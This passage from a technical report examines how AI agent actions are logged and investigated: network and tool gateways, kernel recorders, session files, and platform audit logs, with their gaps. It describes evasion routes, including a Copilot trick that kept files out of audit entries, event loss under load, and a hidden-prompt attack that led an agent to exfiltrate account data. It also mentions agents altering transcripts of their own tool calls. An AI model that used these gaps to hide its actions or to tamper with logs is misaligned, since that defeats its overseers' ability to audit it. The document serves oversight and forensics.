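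A gateway at the network exit can either record the destinations of traffic or decrypt it. A log of destinations is small, contains little private data and doesn't interfere with any program, but it can't show what the agent uploaded. If the log listed an upload of about 420 KB to a file-sharing site shortly before the 412 KB contract disappeared, the similar size would be a reason to look further, but it wouldn't prove that the agent had uploaded the contract.

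To decrypt the agent's traffic, the operator installs its own certificate in the container. The gateway can then decrypt each request, read it and send it to the destination over a new encrypted connection. This shows exactly what the agent sent, including any trace identifier. The log may also accumulate passwords and access tokens that a thief could use. Some programs accept only their own service's certificate, so the operator has to exempt them from decryption or do without them. Investigators need a list of these exemptions, or they may assume the log is complete. Decryption is easier to justify for an agent in its own container than for the employee's whole laptop, because the employee's private browsing doesn't pass through the container's gateway.

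### Measured costs

Published measurements suggest that writing the log takes very little time. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested a controller that checks policies and creates audit events for each workflow. The controller raised the time spent outside MCP calls from about 0.01 to 0.13 milliseconds per workflow. Copying a file took 2.28 milliseconds without the controller and about 0.3 milliseconds longer with it. *Governed MCP* reports 0.73 microseconds per audit record, but this is the time to add a record to the memory buffer, and a gateway that waits for a disk or a central server would take longer. These added times are far shorter than the model's own response time, which *Prompts Don't Protect* puts at half a second to 30 seconds.

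Sending calls through an additional program adds more delay than logging them, but the delay is still small on one machine. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) measured a median of 0.39 milliseconds for an MCP call over a local web connection, compared with 0.01 milliseconds for a direct pipe between two programs. Its figure of 62.4 milliseconds for a remote proxy was calculated from typical network delays, not measured.

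How a gateway presents its tools can matter far more. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran agents through seven widely used gateways. Some gave the agent the full list of tools at once, while others made it search for the ones it needed. With GPT-5.4 and only the tools for the task, an average task took 20.8 seconds with the full list and 30.1 seconds with search. With 1,500 irrelevant tools added, it took 64.1 seconds with the full list and 38.7 seconds with search. The paper also compared task success, cost and resistance to attacks, but not the quality of the logs. When a gateway uses search, the agent may call a general "find and run" tool, so the log entry has to name the tool that actually ran.

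Storage needs more planning than speed does. After 1,000 workflows, the controller in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* held 10,003 audit entries in memory. Its memory use had grown by 7.7 MB, compared with 0.7 MB for a simple access list. The prototype could not export or delete old entries. An operator who deployed it unchanged would lose the log at every restart.

### An example with 40 actions

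None of these figures measures what share of an agent's actions a gateway records. Maxwell's proxy logged all 40 test calls, but every call had been sent through it. He states that coverage of tool traffic is complete only if the agent has no other route, such as direct shell access or a built-in tool for web requests, but many useful agents have both.

Suppose the office agent does a larger job with 40 actions, of which 22 are calls to MCP tools that go through the tool gateway, 12 are shell commands, and 6 use a browser built into the harness.

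| Actions | Number | Model gateway | Tool gateway | Network gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tools | 22 | Requests and returned results | Requests, decisions and replies | Connections to remote tools |
| Shell commands | 12 | Command text and returned output | Nothing | Connections, if a command made any |
| Built-in browser | 6 | Requests and returned page content | Nothing | Sites contacted |

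The tool gateway's log holds 22 of the 40 actions. A reader who had only this log could easily take it for the whole job, because its entries are numbered without gaps and each call has its reply. The log also misses actions without any sign of a gap when an employee who doesn't know that the company has a gateway connects a new MCP server directly in her agent's settings.

Suppose one of the 12 shell commands runs a script that makes 200 network requests, perhaps to look up the delivery status of 200 orders. If we count each request as an action instead of counting the command, the job has 239 actions and the tool gateway's log holds 9% of them. The model gateway records the command, and the script's text if the agent wrote it during the job, but not a list of what the script did. The network gateway may have 200 entries if it decrypts the traffic, but only one if it records just destinations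 and the script sent all its requests over one connection. The company that answered the requests may also have a log, like the package repository in a later section that unintentionally became a record.

Even for the 22 calls it contains, the gateway's log doesn't show what happened after the tool replied, such as whether an email bounced. Maxwell also says that his proxy can't detect servers that falsely report success. Pan and Hou partly address this with a separate verification step, in which the tool rereads the affected data after a change and compares it with the intended result. If the agent requests that step through the gateway, the log will also contain a second reply, which is better evidence of the effect than the first but still comes from the same tool.

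No gateway can read content that the agent encrypted before sending it, even if the gateway decrypts the connection. Tool and network logs also omit the agent's reasons. *Towards an Agent Operating System* gives the example of an agent that interprets "clean up old records" as permission for bulk deletion and calls a delete tool with a wildcard, a symbol that matches every record. A tool gateway would log the wildcard, but the instruction and any written reasoning would be in the model gateway's log or the transcript.

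An operator can record more of the agent's actions by changing its tools. If the browser were an MCP tool behind the gateway, the log would hold 28 of the 40 actions, or 70%. If the agent in the original example had used a cloud storage tool instead of a synchronised working copy, it would have deleted the contract through an MCP call, which would have had its own log entry. The operator can also block all traffic from the container except through the gateways. A tool that someone forgot to connect then fails the first time the agent uses it, so someone notices the omission. The shell commands can't easily go through a tool gateway, so the operator needs operating system logging, down to the kernel, to record what they do inside the container.

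## Recording on the device where the agent runs

The 12 shell commands in the larger job never reached the tool gateway, but each started a program on the employee's laptop, and the laptop's operating system can record that. The agent program usually writes its own session files, and the company's device management system (software an organisation uses to configure, inventory, lock or wipe its computers and phones) also keeps information about the laptop. People tend to call all three records "the device logs", although different programs write them and they cover different things. For the job with the customer folder, they would contain the following.

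| Source | Deletion of the contract | Email to the colleague | What else it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system events | The program that ran, the file's path, the time, the account, success or failure | A connection from the harness to the tool gateway | The same for every other program on the laptop |
| Session files | The delete command and its result | The recipient, the text and the tool's reply | The employee's instruction, the documents as the agent read them |
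| Device management system | Nothing | Nothing | The agent program's name and version, the laptop's settings and its user |

### Operating-system events

A program has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Each such request is known as a system call. A recorder that logs these calls catches the deletion whether the agent typed a delete command or hid it inside a script. On Linux, the entries for the contract might look like this, with all values invented.

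| Time (UTC) | Process | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:42:07.331 | 4180, started by 3902 (the harness) | Starts a shell with the delete command | Success |
| 16:42:07.336 | 4181, started by 4180 | Starts the program "rm" | Success |
| 16:42:07.338 | 4181 | Removes Customers/Hartwell/contract (2).pdf | Success |
| 16:42:08.204 | 2210 (the synchronisation program) | Connects to the cloud storage | Success |

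Linux has long had a built-in recorder. According to *Ellipsis* (2022), the kernel compares each event with the administrator's rules, puts a matching event into a memory buffer and lets the program that triggered it continue. A separate program, auditd, later writes the buffer's contents to disk. Newer recorders use eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel after the kernel has checked that they will finish and can't corrupt its memory. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods with recorders that work from outside the kernel. One outside method takes periodic snapshots of the file system, so it misses any file that a program creates and deletes between two snapshots.

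The "Result" column is needed because the kernel can refuse an operation after the recorder has noted the request. A recorder that looks only at the start of a system call will list a blocked deletion as if it had happened, just as a transcript can list a tool call that never ran. Recorded file names can also be wrong, because a hostile program can change a name in its own memory after the recorder reads it and before the kernel uses it. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of Linux's 407 system calls take at least one argument from the program's memory. Recorders that attach to the kernel's later security checks resist such changes better, because by then the kernel has its own copy. The office agent has no reason to make such a change, but a malicious program it downloaded might.

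Operators also need to check which kernel they are recording. All containers on a Linux machine share that machine's kernel, so one recorder can cover them. On a Windows or Apple laptop, a Linux container normally runs in a virtual machine with its own kernel. The laptop's event log shows that the virtual machine is running but very little of what happens inside it, so the recorder has to run inside the virtual machine.

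### Linking events to the agent's reasons

Like any list of actions, these entries don't show why the agent deleted the contract. Most recorders also leave out the data itself. If the agent had changed a price in the contract, the log would show that a program wrote to the file but not what it wrote.

*AgentSight* is a recorder designed to supply the missing reasons. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, attach eBPF probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt traffic in libraries such as OpenSSL. The probes read the prompts and the model's replies in plain text, without the substitute certificate that a decrypting gateway needs. Other probes record program starts, file access and network connections. The software then links a reply to later events in three ways:

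- by descent, if the agent's process started the process that acted;
- by time, if the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply;
- by content, if the same file name, address or command appears in both.

Removing the contract would probably satisfy all three. AgentSight would omit the connection to the cloud storage, though, because it keeps only events from the agent and the processes the agent started, and the synchronisation program was already running.

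In one test, a web page with a hidden prompt led a coding agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. The recorder AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second AI model that read the merged trace concluded that the actions didn't fit the agent's task. This was a single staged attack, so it gives no detection rate. The second model's explanation is an interpretation, which an investigator should check against the raw events. On three programming tasks with Anthropic's Claude Code, AgentSight increased the running time by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%. AgentSight filters events in the kernel to avoid losing any, but Zheng and colleagues did not measure how many were lost.

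### Agents that use a person's account

All four entries for the contract would carry the employee's user ID, because the agent runs under her account. An investigator can still tell them apart from her own work by following the chain of processes from "rm" through the shell to the harness. That chain breaks when the agent acts through a program that was already open. If an agent that controls the mouse tells the file manager to delete the contract, the event belongs to the file manager, exactly as if the employee had clicked. (The cloud storage has the same difficulty with accounts, which the next section takes up.)

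The remedy is to give the agent its own account. On Linux, an administrator can create one by hand. Windows has a preview feature for this called the agent workspace. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes it as a separate space where each agent has its own account and permissions. In the preview, the workspace runs in a separate Windows session alongside the user's. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. Agents can request access to six of the user's folders, including Documents and Downloads.

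According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), applications that Copilot Actions operates run under the agent's own account, which distinguishes the agent's work from the user's. Microsoft has announced that administrators will be able to use the usual event-log tools to see what agents did under these accounts. Only agents that use the agent workspace get a separate account, so an agent that an employee starts from her own command line still runs under hers.

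The documentation also lists a tamper-evident audit log among its design principles, but only as something Windows should be able to provide, so an operator shouldn't assume it exists. For now, investigators may get more help from a known fault in which Windows fails to remove an agent account's profile folder from some company computers when the conversation closes. The folder's name typically ends in "_$", and finding such a folder suggests an agent account existed on that computer. Microsoft was working on a fix when it last updated the page in December 2025.

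### Events lost under heavy load

When programs make system calls faster than auditd can empty the buffer, the buffer fills and events are lost. eBPF recorders have buffers too. Datadog, a vendor of monitoring software, found in its first benchmarks that its recorder dropped events on some hosts, so it moved most of the filtering into the kernel to reduce the load.

Two research groups measured the losses by running programs that make a known number of system calls. The tests in *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) included a simulated mail server, a script that repeatedly starts a tiny program, and the compilation of the Linux kernel. Houssel and colleagues made 50,000 web connections, wrote 50,000 files and started 50,000 programs.

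| Recorder | Share of events lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| auditd | None, but the tests ran 5 to 8 times slower | Sekar and colleagues |
| Sysdig | About 60% with the mail server, almost none in compilation, over 95% at worst | Sekar and colleagues |
| Tracee and Tetragon | About 90% with the mail server | Sekar and colleagues |
| SPADE, which uses auditd | 91% to 99% | Houssel and colleagues |
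| CamFlow | 95% to 96% in two tests, none in the third | Houssel and colleagues |
| ConProv | Over 97% | Houssel and colleagues |
| eAudit | None | Both |

Sekar and colleagues saw a slowdown but no loss with auditd, while Houssel and colleagues saw loss with SPADE, even though SPADE gets its events from auditd. Linux Audit can make programs wait until the buffer has room, which would explain the slowdown without loss. Sekar and colleagues also tuned auditd for the best performance, whereas Houssel and colleagues left SPADE at its default settings and counted the events that reached its finished graph. Some of the loss may therefore have happened in SPADE and not in auditd. An investigator can use only the events that reach the stored record, so that share matters more than where the loss happened.

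eAudit's result is convincing because a second group reproduced it. It writes a plain stream of events and leaves the work of connecting them for later, which is partly why it keeps up. But Houssel and colleagues list it as no longer maintained, so a company that adopted it would have to look after the code itself.

These tests put far more load on the recorders than the office agent does when it tidies a folder, and its seven tool calls would cause few losses, if any. A coding agent that compiles and tests a large program is closer to the test conditions. Even in compilation, Tracee and Tetragon lost a significant share of events, while Sysdig lost almost none. Other software on the laptop can also cause losses if it fills the same buffer. Losses cluster at the busiest moments, so a log that has 95% of the day's events may have very few from the ten busy minutes when an agent was out of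 control.

Recording less is the most practical protection. With eBPF, an operator can attach the recorder to one container, so that events elsewhere never trigger it. In the test that started 50,000 programs, Houssel and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.45% with this method and 1.66% when the recorder captured everything and discarded irrelevant events afterwards. If the synchronisation program runs inside the container, the recorder would also capture its connection to the cloud storage, which AgentSight's filter would drop.

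Filtering saves a lot of storage too. Three minutes of the mail-server test produced 9 GB of log with Sysdig, 26 GB with auditd and 41 GB with CamFlow. The operator should also save the recorder's count of dropped events, which Linux Audit keeps, because the log may look continuous even when events are missing.

### The session files of OpenClaw

Session files contain the conversation and tool calls that operating-system events lack. The most detailed study of these files is Gruber and Hilgert's *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which they describe as the first forensic analysis of a personal AI assistant. It covers OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through services such as Telegram or WhatsApp. OpenClaw can run shell commands, send email and control a browser.

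They installed version 2026.2.2-3 in a virtual machine running Debian Linux and first read the source code to find where the program might store data. Then they carried out one action at a time, such as installing the agent, sending it a message, adding a calendar event or starting a subagent (a temporary helper that handles part of the main agent's task). After each action they saved an image of the whole disk and compared it with the previous one. Once they had filtered out the system's background activity, the remaining differences showed which files the action had created, changed, renamed or deleted. They opened these files and checked the contents against what they had typed.

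Nearly everything was in a hidden folder named .openclaw in the user's home directory. The main exception was the runtime logs, which OpenClaw writes to the system's folder for temporary files.

| File | Contents | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| agents/[agent]/sessions/[session].jsonl | Messages, tool calls with arguments, results, and any reasoning the provider returned | Stays on disk, under a new name after a deletion |
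| agents/[agent]/sessions/sessions.json | Index of sessions, with model and channel | Loses a session's entry when the user deletes the session |
| openclaw.json and its .bak copies | Current and earlier settings | Earlier versions survive as backups |
| cron/runs/[job].jsonl | Times and outcomes of scheduled tasks | OpenClaw adds to it after each run |
| subagents/runs.json | Each subagent's task, start and end | Entries may go as soon as the subagent finishes, or by default an hour after it started |
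| /tmp/openclaw/openclaw-[date].log | Runtime events, including the start and end of tool calls | 24 hours |

The first of these is the transcript. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index and adds ".deleted" and a timestamp to the transcript's name. The text stays on the disk, and the timestamp shows when the session was deleted. This protects the transcript when a user clears her history in the program, but not when a person or an agent deletes or edits the file directly.

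The 24-hour limit for the logs is fixed in the code, so an operator can't extend it in the settings. But OpenClaw deletes old logs only when it starts or when someone changes its logging settings. An agent that has been running for a week may therefore still have a week of logs. Restarting it would delete most of them, so an investigator should copy the folder first. On many Linux systems, restarting the computer also empties the temporary folder.

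### What an investigator can infer from the files

If the office agent were OpenClaw, the investigator would search the transcripts for the contract's file name and find the tool call with the delete command. As in Codex, the call and its result share an identifier. For a shell command, the result can include the exit code and the duration. Above the call, she would find the documents the agent had opened and, before those, the employee's message about tidying the folder. For messages sent through Telegram, the transcript can also contain the sender's name and user ID, which would help identify who gave the instruction if several people could instruct the agent.

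If the log for that day still exists, the investigator can check the transcript against it, because both contain tool call identifiers. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests someone has tampered with the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert published a tool that automates this comparison. For a contract that nobody misses for six weeks, the log would almost certainly be gone, and she would have no second record from OpenClaw to check the transcript against.

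Some entries are easy to misread. When the main agent starts a subagent, the subagent's transcript lists the main agent's instructions under the role "user", as if a person had typed them. Scheduled tasks can produce actions with no request just before them, so anyone reading the transcript should check the task's run history before concluding that the agent acted on its own. The transcript also contains more than the employee saw. With some models, such as Google's Gemini, OpenClaw forwards only the final text, not the tool calls, so a delete command in the file isn't evidence that the employee knew about it.

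The complete input that OpenClaw assembled for the model at each step can't be recovered, because OpenClaw doesn't store it. With current leading models, the full reasoning usually can't be recovered either, because the transcript contains only a summary. The same request can also leave different traces. When asked for a reminder under fixed conditions, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks, so a missing schedule entry doesn't prove that nobody asked for a reminder.

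The study covers one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system, and the researchers left out working memory and network traffic. They also didn't test how long the files survive in normal use. Anyone relying on their list of files should check it against the installed version. On Windows, the recommended installation uses WSL2, a Linux environment in a virtual machine, so the folder would be inside that virtual machine.

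To make the findings useful for other agents, Gruber and Hilgert sorted the traces into five categories: reasoning, identity and settings, accumulated knowledge, communication, and actions. They then applied the categories to an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents. That study had recovered neither reasoning nor structured records of actions, partly because AutoGen's developers had deprecated its runtime logging. Developers decide whether an agent keeps session files, and an operator should find out whether it does before deploying it.

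*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) offers a wider checklist in the form of a forensic model that groups traces by the stage of an AI system's life in which they arise. For the stage in which developers build an AI model into a larger product, it advises investigators to list the software components first and then look for the traces of each one. For the office agent, the list would include the synchronisation program, which someone who opened only the agent's own folder would miss. The forensic model also includes backups and version history, so a backup of the laptop may contain a session file from before anyone edited it. In the stage that covers preparing data, the paper notes that operating-system traces of programs and file changes can remain when other traces are gone, and this should also hold when someone has deleted a transcript.

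### Device management systems

A device management system uses a component on each laptop or phone that reports to a central service and applies the settings it receives. The service keeps the latest report. For the laptop in the example, this might show that Employee 117 uses laptop 14, that the agent program is version 4.2.1, that file auditing must be on, and that the laptop last reported at 14:10 on 5 October. It would not show the deletion at 16:42. Each report describes the device at one moment, so an agent that someone installs and removes between two reports may never appear.

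This still helps an investigator, because it shows which version of the agent she should be looking at and whether the laptop should have been recording events that afternoon. It can also reveal agents that the company didn't know about. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced new functions for Intune, its management system, to help IT departments govern AI on devices. *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, a specialist's summary of the conference (Burgerhout, 2026), explains that a preview version finds agents on managed devices and marks a device as noncompliant if it has an unapproved one. Another Microsoft service then blocks that device from company data. Approved agents run under Intune's policies in Microsoft Execution Containers, which are now generally available on Windows, according to PCtipp's *Windows für hybride Intelligenz*. "Compliant" in this system means only that the agents on the device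 are approved, so an investigator can't use that status to learn what they did.

Administrators can also use Intune to switch the Windows agent workspace on or off and to require Windows to record certain events. To record file deletions, Windows needs both the general audit setting and a rule on the folder. If the company turns on only the general setting, its management system will show that auditing is on, but the log will contain no deletions. The events stay on the laptop until something forwards them to a central store.

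Apple's and Google's management interfaces both let an administrator list installed apps, enforce settings and erase devices remotely. On company-owned Android devices, an administrator can also turn on a security log that records when apps start, but not what an agent does inside an app. Inventories of ordinary apps may also miss agents that people install as command-line packages.

Remote erasure can do the most damage to an investigation. A full wipe removes the session files, the container and every event that the laptop hasn't yet forwarded. On recent Apple devices, the command destroys the encryption keys, so whatever remains in storage is unreadable. Reinstalling the operating system on a clean disk has much the same effect for an investigator. An IT department may routinely do either when a laptop behaves strangely, and the inventory will then list it as healthy and compliant.

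If anyone might need the record, the IT department should disconnect the laptop from the network, copy the session files and event logs, and preferably image the disk before wiping anything. It should avoid restarting the agent in the meantime. Disconnecting the laptop also keeps a pending wipe command from reaching it. A wipe that nobody connects with an incident is harder to guard against. If the employee gets a new laptop in the six weeks before the customer asks for the contract, the company will probably erase the old one for its next user.

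## Recording in the platform's administration logs

Wiping the laptop doesn't affect the records outside companies keep on their own servers. A platform audit log is the activity record that a cloud or AI provider keeps and shows to a customer's administrators. The job with the customer folder could have left entries in two such logs. The cloud storage provider's log has the deletion, and the AI provider's log may have the session in which the agent requested it. Neither an ordinary employee nor an agent working under her account can edit these logs. But the provider decides which events its log contains, how soon they appear and how long they stay.

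### How an event reaches the administrator

When the contract disappears from the cloud storage, the storage service creates an event with the time, the account and the file. The provider's logging system keeps or discards the event depending on its type and the customer's licence and settings. It indexes the events it keeps so that administrators can search or export them. Microsoft's compliance service, Purview, has a search page, a command-line tool and a programming interface for this.

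No later step can recover a log event that the service never created. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not log certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. These included changes to an agent's sharing, authentication and logging settings. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but logging for two of the four affected event types later became unreliable again and was still unreliable in March 2026. Administrators can monitor the sessions and tool calls of customer-built agents through Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing agents, only after the developer adds reporting code.

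Licences and settings cause other gaps. Microsoft requires a licence for each user whose activity it logs. For AI applications from other companies, it charges by the number of entries and logs nothing until the customer turns this on. Anthropic's equivalent is the Compliance API, through which a customer's software retrieves records. The *Compliance API FAQ* explains that the event log starts when the customer first enables the API, and that nobody can recover events from a period when it was off.

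Some events are not logged even when all logging is enabled. Microsoft (2025) began logging administrators' changes to Copilot agents only in late October and November 2025. In *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, Asböck (2026) blocked several agents and searched the log. He found entries for some of the blocks, but none for blocks of Microsoft's prebuilt agents or of agents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage service.

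Entries also take time to appear. Microsoft gives a typical delay of 60 to 90 minutes for its core services and commits to no maximum, so an administrator who searches Purview half an hour after an incident may find no entries and wrongly conclude that nothing happened. Anthropic gives a delay of one minute for most events.

Delays can also cause permanent losses in a customer's own copy. Suppose a program collects new entries every hour, and at 17:00 it requests everything from 16:00 to 17:00. If an event from 16:59 becomes searchable only at 17:02, that request misses it, and so does the next, which starts at 17:00. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* recommends overlapping the periods and removing duplicates by entry number. The interface supplies no total count or checksum, so Anthropic also advises customers to save each export's record count and its start and end points.

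### What administrators can retrieve

Microsoft's entries for Copilot, its AI assistant, are mostly references to content stored elsewhere. Anthropic's Activity Feed lists events such as sign-ins and file uploads without the text of any conversation. Anthropic also keeps session transcripts, described in *Retrieve session transcripts*, which contain the conversation and the tool calls. The table compares Microsoft's entries with these transcripts, based on each company's documentation on the dates shown.

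| | Copilot and agents in Purview, February 2026 | Claude sessions on the user's computer, November 2026 | Claude sessions in the cloud, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Message numbers, no text | Full text | Full text |
| Tool calls | Plugins; also calls to tools for agents in Agent 365 (undated page) | Arguments and results, cut at 10,000 bytes unless the administrator asks for more | Same |
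| Files touched | Name, location, type of access, success or failure | Text that Claude read; placeholders for PDFs and images | Text that Claude read; other content omitted |
| Actions on the user's own machine | No field among the common ones | Only what appears in tool calls and results | Only what appears in tool calls and results |
| Retention period | 180 days in the standard version (undated page) | Six years, or the customer's own period; 30 days under the settings for US health data | No default period |
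| Stated exclusions | Other companies' AI applications, unless the customer pays for logging | Reasoning, system prompt, tool definitions; sessions under a zero-retention agreement | Reasoning, tool definitions, deleted sessions |

OpenAI, Google and Amazon have their own administration logs, and an operator can use the rows of this table as a list of questions to ask about them. A company that uses only Claude may need the answers too, because Anthropic's transcripts omit sessions in which its coding agent, Claude Code, reaches the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. The transcripts also omit Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, even though the table's last column covers other cloud sessions.

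With only Microsoft's entry, the investigator of the deleted contract would know which documents the assistant opened but not what the employee had asked for. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says a separate Purview tool "attempts to retrieve the chat text", which is a weaker guarantee than storing the text in the entry.

Suppose instead that the office agent were Anthropic's Cowork, running on the laptop. The transcript would contain the employee's instruction, the delete command and its result. Anthropic builds the transcript from the requests that reach its servers and installs nothing on the laptop, so the coverage is similar to that of a model gateway. A deletion inside a script would not have its own entry. If the model received the contract as a PDF, the transcript would contain only a placeholder in place of its text.

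These transcripts could mislead her in two ways. A long script may be cut off before the line with the file name, so a search for the contract would miss the script unless she had requested the longer version, which allows about one megabyte per item. Some of the model's earlier replies may also come from the history that the harness sends with each request. If Anthropic can't match such a reply to one it captured, it labels the reply as supplied by the client, which means it hasn't verified that the model wrote it.

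### The Copilot gap

When Microsoft 365 Copilot summarises a file, the audit entry should list that file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how this failed in 2025. On 4 July, while testing a product that relied on these entries, Zack Korman noticed that the log sometimes omitted files Copilot had used. He then found that he could cause the omission by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way without leaving the usual audit record.

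Korman reported the fault at once. Microsoft rated it "important" and told him that it would release the full fix on 17 August and did not plan to inform customers. According to an update to Korman's article, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a repeat of the test on 22 August. The tester asked Copilot to find and summarise a recent document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and this time the audit entry included the files Copilot had consulted. This single test shows that the original method of keeping files out of the entry had stopped working, but not that every way of reaching a file now produces a proper entry.

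An administrator can test the log by asking Copilot to summarize a harmless file with an unusual name twice, once normally and once without a link. After a few hours, the log entries for both requests should list the file. Any administrator could have run this test before the fix, and it is worth repeating after updates because the Copilot Studio fault came back. The administrator can also compare the log entries with the separate compliance record in the user's mailbox, where Office 365 for IT Pros found a list of the files Copilot had consulted.

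If the entry for an interaction before 18 August 2025 lists no file, Copilot may still have read one. Under the standard retention period, the last of those entries expired in mid-February 2026, so many customers can no longer check how much was missing. Microsoft has since extended the format to record whether each access succeeded and whether the system detected hidden instructions in the file. Both details appear in its documentation of February 2026 but not in the version of November 2025. The record of hidden instructions would be useful to anyone who suspects that the agent deleted the contract because of instructions in a document.

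### The Cowork gap

In March 2026, Anthropic's own help page, *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026), stated that the audit logs, the Compliance API and the data exports did not include Cowork activity. It told customers who needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. But Cowork was on by default, so an administrator who hadn't read the page could easily have assumed that the existing logs covered it.

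The administrator could have corrected that assumption by putting the same unusual phrase into an ordinary Claude chat and a Cowork task, then searching for it through the Compliance API. At that time, the search should have returned only the chat.

Cowork stored conversation history on users' computers. Administrators could not export it centrally, but they could stream events to their own systems in OpenTelemetry, an open format for monitoring data. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced additions to this stream, including the files Cowork had read or changed and whether a person had approved each action. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says that current versions leave out prompts, responses and tool arguments unless the company using Cowork turns them on through its device management system.

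Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced transcripts for both products, initially in beta. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a vendor's blog post, dates the release to 11 August. By the end of October, Anthropic described the transcripts as stable.

This closed the gap for new sessions at companies on the Enterprise plan that have enabled the Compliance API. Companies on the smaller Team plan still can't retrieve the transcripts. Transcripts are also missing for sessions that ended before Anthropic began capturing a company's sessions, so an investigator looking into something Cowork did in March has to search the employee's computer or the company's own event stream.

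Anthropic lets companies record laptop activity that the transcripts miss by running their own security sensor inside the virtual machine where Cowork runs its code. This option was in beta on macOS and Windows in November 2026 and doesn't cover cloud sessions.

### Whose name is in the log

The office agent used the employee's account, but the company could have given it its own identity or a service account, which automated programs use and often share. The log entry for the same deletion would then look different. All values here are invented.

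| Field | Employee's login | Shared service account | Agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 16:42:08 UTC | 16:42:08 UTC | 16:42:08 UTC |
| Account | employee117@example.com | svc-automation | office-agent-3 |
| Account type | User | Service | Agent |
| Started by | Empty | Empty | Employee 117 |
| Operation | Deleted contract (2).pdf | Deleted contract (2).pdf | Deleted contract (2).pdf |
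| What a reader can conclude | The employee or a program signed in as her deleted the file | Some program with access to this account deleted it | The agent deleted it in a job that she started |

When an agent uses a person's login, an investigator needs a second record, such as the chain of processes on the laptop, to tell the agent's actions from the person's. Some platforms mark the agent's actions in their own logs. When Copilot opens a file, Microsoft's log records a "CopilotInteraction" entry under the user's name instead of the ordinary file-access entry, and the entry can also include the agent's name and version. A search for only ordinary file-access entries would miss everything the user read through Copilot.

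An entry labelled as a user's action may record something the user didn't do. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* warns that some of the company's background processes appear under the affected user's name. An entry for a "viewed" chat shows that an app loaded the chat, possibly in the background, but not that anyone read it.

With a shared account, the log shows which credential was used but not who or what used it. For a request made with an API key (a secret code that identifies a program to a service), Anthropic's feed records the key's number, the network address and the name of the calling software. If five agents share the key and run on the same server, these details may be identical for all of them. Giving each agent its own key is an easy way to avoid this.

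Log entries are clearest when an agent has its own identity. When a scheduled Cowork task runs in the cloud, Anthropic leaves the user field empty, enters the agent's ID and records the person who started the run in a separate field. But if an investigator filters the list of cloud sessions by an employee's user ID, the results exclude every session that an agent owns, including those the employee started. Microsoft tells administrators to audit each agent in Agent 365 as they would a user, but the sign-in log for agents' own identities was still in preview in May 2026, according to *Control 3.14*, a third-party guide for financial firms.

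Several people may also give instructions to one agent. In Claude Tag, which employees message through the chat service Slack, the field for the person who started a session can be empty. Anthropic records the sender of each message where it can, so an investigator should check the senders before deciding whose authority the agent acted on.

### Dependence on the provider

A customer can't repair a provider's log and may not learn that it needs repairing. Microsoft didn't tell customers about the Copilot fault, so administrators had no reason to doubt their log entries. A provider can also withdraw information about logging delays. *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data*, on michev.info, documents that Microsoft published a table of these delays until April 2022 and then replaced it with the general statement about 60 to 90 minutes.

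Companies should test their access to the records before an incident, because it depends on having the right account and key. At Anthropic, the customer's primary owner has to enable the Compliance API for an Enterprise organisation, and an ordinary administrator's key gives access to the Activity Feed but not the transcripts. If the customer encrypts its data with its own key and that key becomes unavailable, the transcripts of sessions on users' computers become unavailable too. Anthropic logs each use of the API, so companies can also see who has been reading the records.

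Purview's standard retention period of 180 days would be enough for the contract, but it is a few days short of the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act. According to ASD, Australia's signals intelligence agency, customers can extend the period to ten years with extra licences, and its own manual recommends keeping certain logs for at least seven years. If an Anthropic customer shortens its retention period, it immediately loses access to older transcripts of sessions on users' computers, and lengthening the period again doesn't restore them.

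Customers can remedy this by regularly exporting the records to storage they control. Anthropic recommends saving each export with its source, the search settings, the time and a hash of every record. This preserves what the provider supplied that day, including any errors.

Exporting entries also protects against format changes. On 24 September 2026, Anthropic removed file names from its Activity Feed, including from entries made before that date. Administrators can use a file's number to look up its name, but only if the file hasn't been deleted. A company that exported its entries before the change still has the names.

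## Protecting the record and proving it was not altered

A company that exports its log entries has to protect its own copy. Anyone who doubts the record of the deleted contract will ask who could have changed it since 5 October. If the harness saved the transcript inside the container, the agent could have changed it. Agents have altered records they had access to, and a later section covers the altered tool calls found in transcripts from July 2026. Cryptography can reveal later changes to a log, but it works best when the agent can't write to the log.

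### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

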